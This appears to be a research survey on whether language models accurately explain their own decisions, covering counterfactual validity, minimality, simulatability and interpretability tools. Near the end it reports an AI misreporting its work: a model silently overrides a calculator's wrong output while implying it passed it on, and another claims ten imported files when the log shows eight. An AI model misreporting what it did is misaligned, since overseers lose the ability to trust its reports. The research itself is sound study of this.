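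An advantage that comes from seeing real inputs can also be mistaken for one that comes from access to internals. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough for an evaluator to estimate a model's failure rate in real use if she has a probe that can detect the situations in which the model fails. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, about 62,000 samples are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But the evaluator draws these samples from real use. If she can also tell whether each output is a failure, a standard statistical bound gives about 740 samples without any probe. Much of her advantage over an ordinary tester therefore comes from the real inputs.

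Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie in their training examples if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. But a model may explain a loan refusal falsely because it has no information about how it reached the refusal. In that case, it isn't hiding a truth that a probe could detect, and an evaluator can only compare its explanation with what it does when the application changes.

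## How accurate language models are about their own decisions

An evaluator can check a language model's account of its own decision without access to the model's internals. Suppose a model refuses a loan and says that it would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. The evaluator can change the income to £45,000 and submit the application again, in a new conversation because the model's earlier answer might influence the new one. A second refusal would show that the statement was false, unless the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

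### Ways to score a self-description

Tests of this kind go back to Miles Turpin and co-authors (2023). They put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. If removing the hint changes the answer, the hint was a cause of that answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how several groups have since trained models to mention such hints, or to predict whether an answer would change without them. But a hint is a single cause planted by the researchers, so success with hints may not carry over to other causes. One training method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

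Researchers now use three broader measures:

- *Validity:* a statement that a certain change would have led to a different answer is valid if the model really gives that answer after the change.
- *Minimality:* the change is minimal if no smaller one would have been enough.
- *Counterfactual simulatability:* an explanation is useful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

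A valid explanation can still be of little use. "With an income of £10 million you would have got the loan" is probably true of most banks, but it hardly helps the applicant. Simulatability also covers explanations that don't name a specific alternative, such as "I mainly looked at your income". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test of simulatability. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation, so any improvement is due to the explanation.

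An explanation can score well on this measure even if it describes a bad policy. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If this is true, an evaluator knows exactly which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

### The smallest change that would have made a difference

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on tasks with so few possible inputs that they could establish a model's whole decision rule by collecting its prediction for every one. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible people. In two others, the models predicted whether each of 1,600 houses was priced above $1.5 million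 and whether each of 1,936 patients had heart disease.

For every profile, the researchers also asked the model how the input would have to change for it to give the opposite answer. They asked for any such change in one version of the question and for the smallest in the other. Since they had the complete table of predictions, they could check whether the change worked and whether a smaller one would have.

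| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Validity for income, average of the seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly minimal answers, average over models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of valid answers by OpenAI's o3, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Average overshoot of valid answers by o3, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The overshoot is how far a change goes beyond the smallest one that would have been enough, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. For income, an overshoot of 0.16 is equivalent to adding about 25 more years to someone's age than necessary.

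When any change to the input that altered the prediction was acceptable, the models ensured the result by changing far more than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 named the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction.

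Unstable predictions could explain these failures, since a statement might be true when the model makes it and false when the researchers check it. To test this, they gave Llama 3.3 70B 50 rewordings of the income question, with settings that increased random variation. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. This is good evidence against this explanation, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

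Trouble with measuring distance doesn't fully explain the failures either. When the researchers gave the models four houses and asked which was closest to a fifth, the three reasoning models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The other models were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so trouble with measuring distance may explain some of their failures.

A more likely explanation is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never considered what it would answer after the change, and often wrote as if the question were about some other model. But telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for knowing how it would behave in a separate conversation.

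These models date from early 2025 or before, and size seems to matter for the smaller ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with freely available weights, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified film reviews or the logical relation between two sentences, tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited text. The share of edits that changed the model's answer as intended rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

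Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its results, but they tested no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters. The tasks also differ. In a film review, replacing "terrible" with "great" is an obvious way to change the answer, but nothing about a person's age shows at what age a model's answer would change. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so their results don't show that large models can find the point where their answer changes.

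They also found that prompts can make explanations look better than they are. In one version, the model first named the words its answer was based on and then changed them. Its edits were smaller and closer to the passages human annotators considered relevant, but they changed the answer less often. An evaluator who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

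### Whether explanations help an observer

A loan officer may not know the exact income at which she would have approved an application, but still be right that income mattered more than savings. Such a statement can help an applicant predict her other decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much explanations help predictors anticipate a model's other decisions, using 18 models including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They wanted a measure that would still work for newer models, which are less often misled by planted hints.

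They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors, and the score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

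If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations are misleading on the whole.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain across models was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.

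Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Chance may play a part in such cases because the researchers collected only one answer per question. For two models, they also ran every question many times and calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that always guessed the model's most frequent answer. That gain was 78% for one model and 91% for the other, while the actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall is not due to chance.

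Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tested whether models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example replacing Claude 4.5's explanation with GPT-5's. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

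But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so another capable model, after seeing one question and one answer, could write most of what helped the predictors. Even the remaining advantage might not come from introspection. A model may be better at guessing the reasons for its own answers because it guesses with the same habits of judgement that produced them, just as a doctor can guess why a colleague trained at the same hospital ordered a test.

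People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to answer.

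The 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions on 700 questions, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The model judge and the participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so a test that relies on model judges may not show what people learn from an explanation.

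Some participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead without containing anything false. In one case, the model compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine the model's next answer.

### Odd behaviour in ordinary prompts

Because real users rarely give a model a list of four features, Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. They ran a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had another language model pick out anything strange. An automated investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collected new responses for each edit, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate model judged how well the results supported the investigator's explanation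 of the behaviour.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said that the range was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator's edits revealed why:

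| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Names "max" and "min" changed to "upper" and "lower" | About 57% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | About 20% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | About 93% |
| Comment added that explains what the two values do | About 73% |

The names misled Gemma even though it had done the arithmetic correctly earlier in the same response. The rest of the script had almost no effect. A reader could guess this cause from the original response alone, but would need the edits to distinguish it from other plausible causes.

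Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such edits to test three tools for reading a model's internal values. One answers questions about those values in plain language, another describes them in free text, and the third breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour, first from the conversation alone and then with a tool.

The score is the chance that the predictor rates an edit that mattered as more likely to matter than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.50. None of the three tools helped Opus predict Gemma's behaviour. It scored 0.814 without a tool and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and one reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

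This is surprising because all three tools had helped researchers find goals or secrets that developers had deliberately trained into a model. Such goals often show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In Gemma's case, the cause is in the prompt, but the predictor lacks the link between the names and the mistake. Such a link appeared in the output of the tool that writes free text for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered.

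The tools may still be useful despite this result. Anthropic has used them for questions that no edit to a prompt can settle, such as whether a model silently suspects it is being tested. But there is less reason to trust them on questions whose answers nobody can check if they don't help when researchers can check the answer.

### Training models to describe themselves

In a second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved considerably on new behaviours and came close to Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations.

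The training also carried over to hints, which it had not included. In one test, users gave their own opinion on a moral question and the model agreed. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, always said its answer would have been different without the user's opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and in 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, always denied any influence before training, and afterwards recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

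When the researchers instead trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Before training, the explanations hadn't helped predictors. The trained models had learned to name specific edits that they said would have changed their behaviour, but they were often wrong about these edits. A weak predictor may benefit from even a rough indication of what matters, while a strong one already predicts well from the conversation and loses accuracy if it trusts a confident but wrong explanation.

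This seems to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where every model's explanations helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A question about heart disease lists a few features whose relevance is widely known, so a model that says it relied on chest pain and age will often be roughly right. Their own prompts are long and open-ended, and they selected cases in which the model did something odd, which makes a sensible explanation less likely to be correct.

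The strength of the predictors may matter too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the most capable models available as predictors, and Hong and Roth's stronger judge gained only half as much from explanations as the weaker one. Together, the studies suggest that explanations help most when decisions are routine and observers would otherwise predict badly, so they would help less when a skilled auditor investigates a strange refusal.

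The studies also disagree about whether models have privileged self-knowledge, but they compared models' self-predictions with predictions by different outsiders. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the outsider had seen a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples of one model's behaviour, then repeated this with the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This suggests that much of the advantage in the February study could come from familiarity that an outsider can acquire.

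The question is still open. An earlier study with the same two models found privileged access in tests with hints, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports another kind of evidence. Training a model to describe itself can change how it behaves, which makes the descriptions in its training data outdated. The trained models' descriptions nevertheless matched their new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in that data.

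### A calculator result that a model ignored

A model can also misreport what it did, which is often easier to check because a log may show what happened. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of language models that use software tools, gives the example of a model that claims to have imported all ten files when the log shows only eight. Its scoring rules count this claim as deception, but would not count a report that eight files were imported and two failed.

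Kit Fraser-Taliente and co-authors (2026) documented a case of misreporting, which Karvonen and colleagues summarise. A model used a calculator that returned a wrong result, silently ignored that result, and reported the correct answer. According to the researchers, the problem was easy enough for the model to solve while reading it, and the model gave more weight to its own result than to the calculator's.

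If the reply implies that the number came from the calculator, it is deceptive under Abramowitz and Mattei's revised definition, even though the number is correct. The calculator's output was part of the profile on which the model based its final answer, and the reply implies a different output. A user who checks only the answer will find nothing wrong.

A model may appear to pass on a broken calculator's output when it has actually given the correct answer instead. This doesn't matter to a user who only needs a correct answer, but it matters to an engineer who requires the model to pass on whatever the calculator returns, because the model has broken this requirement while appearing to meet it. She may also keep using the broken calculator.

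### Which of the errors are deceptive

The same definition applies to the experiments. In the following cases, the model gives its actual input and answer correctly, so any deception is counterfactual. The first case is an invented example of the most common error in the income task.

| Statement | What the model does after the change | Material to someone who requires | Immaterial to someone who requires |
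|---|---|---|---|
| "If she were 35 with a bachelor's degree, I would have predicted over $50,000" | Still predicts less | A rule that predicts over $50,000 for such a person | A correct prediction for the actual person |
| GPT-5.2: it stays on course because it avoids active measures | Swerves when the men and women swap places | Equal treatment of men and women | As few deaths as possible |
| Qwen3-8B: it picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list because it was a big hit | Picks it in 4 of 30 responses instead of all 30 when it comes last in the list instead of first | A choice that doesn't depend on the order of the list | Any choice from the list |

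The cartoon case is less clear than the other two. The model gave this reason in its reasoning before the answer, so a user might never see it. The reason is also vague. A model could favour both famous programmes and the first item on a list, so the statement is deceptive only if it implies that fame decided the choice. The effect of list order would matter much more if an employer used the model to choose between applicants.

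Gemma's mistake about the random numbers isn't on the list because it is a false statement about code. The definition covers it only if Gemma then gives a false account of how it reached its answer.

How often a model deceives in this sense depends on the question. When models could name any change that would have altered the decision, 97% of their statements about income were true, although most revealed little about the rule. Naming the smallest such change is harder, because the answer also implies that every smaller change would have failed. Only 14.9% of these answers were exactly right, so about 85% implied a false rule. The models hadn't become less honest between the two questions. A developer could also lower a model's measured rate of deception just by training it to give extreme examples.

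Many of these false statements wouldn't matter to most people. If a model puts the boundary at 38 years instead of 40, someone who objects only to the use of sex or race will reach the same verdict. In the February study's income task, explanations tended to be more misleading when education and occupation changed, while changes in race, sex and age made no difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't mainly hiding social bias, but the dilemma with four men and four women shows that an average can obscure an important case.

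None of the experiments establishes whether a model meant to mislead anyone. DeepSeek's reasoning traces suggest that it didn't know its own boundary, which would make its errors honest, but these traces are also self-descriptions and may be inaccurate. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, leaves intention out of its definition of deception because a transcript doesn't show it. *AgentDecept* counts silence about a fact as concealment only if there is evidence that the model knew the fact, but such evidence doesn't establish that the model wanted to hide it.

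The experiments also gave the models no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say it remains unknown whether the explanations would be as accurate if a model had something to gain by hiding its reasons. To find out, researchers would have to keep the decisions the same and vary what the model gains if people believe its explanation. The error rates measured so far could serve as a baseline, since models get many explanations wrong even without such an incentive.
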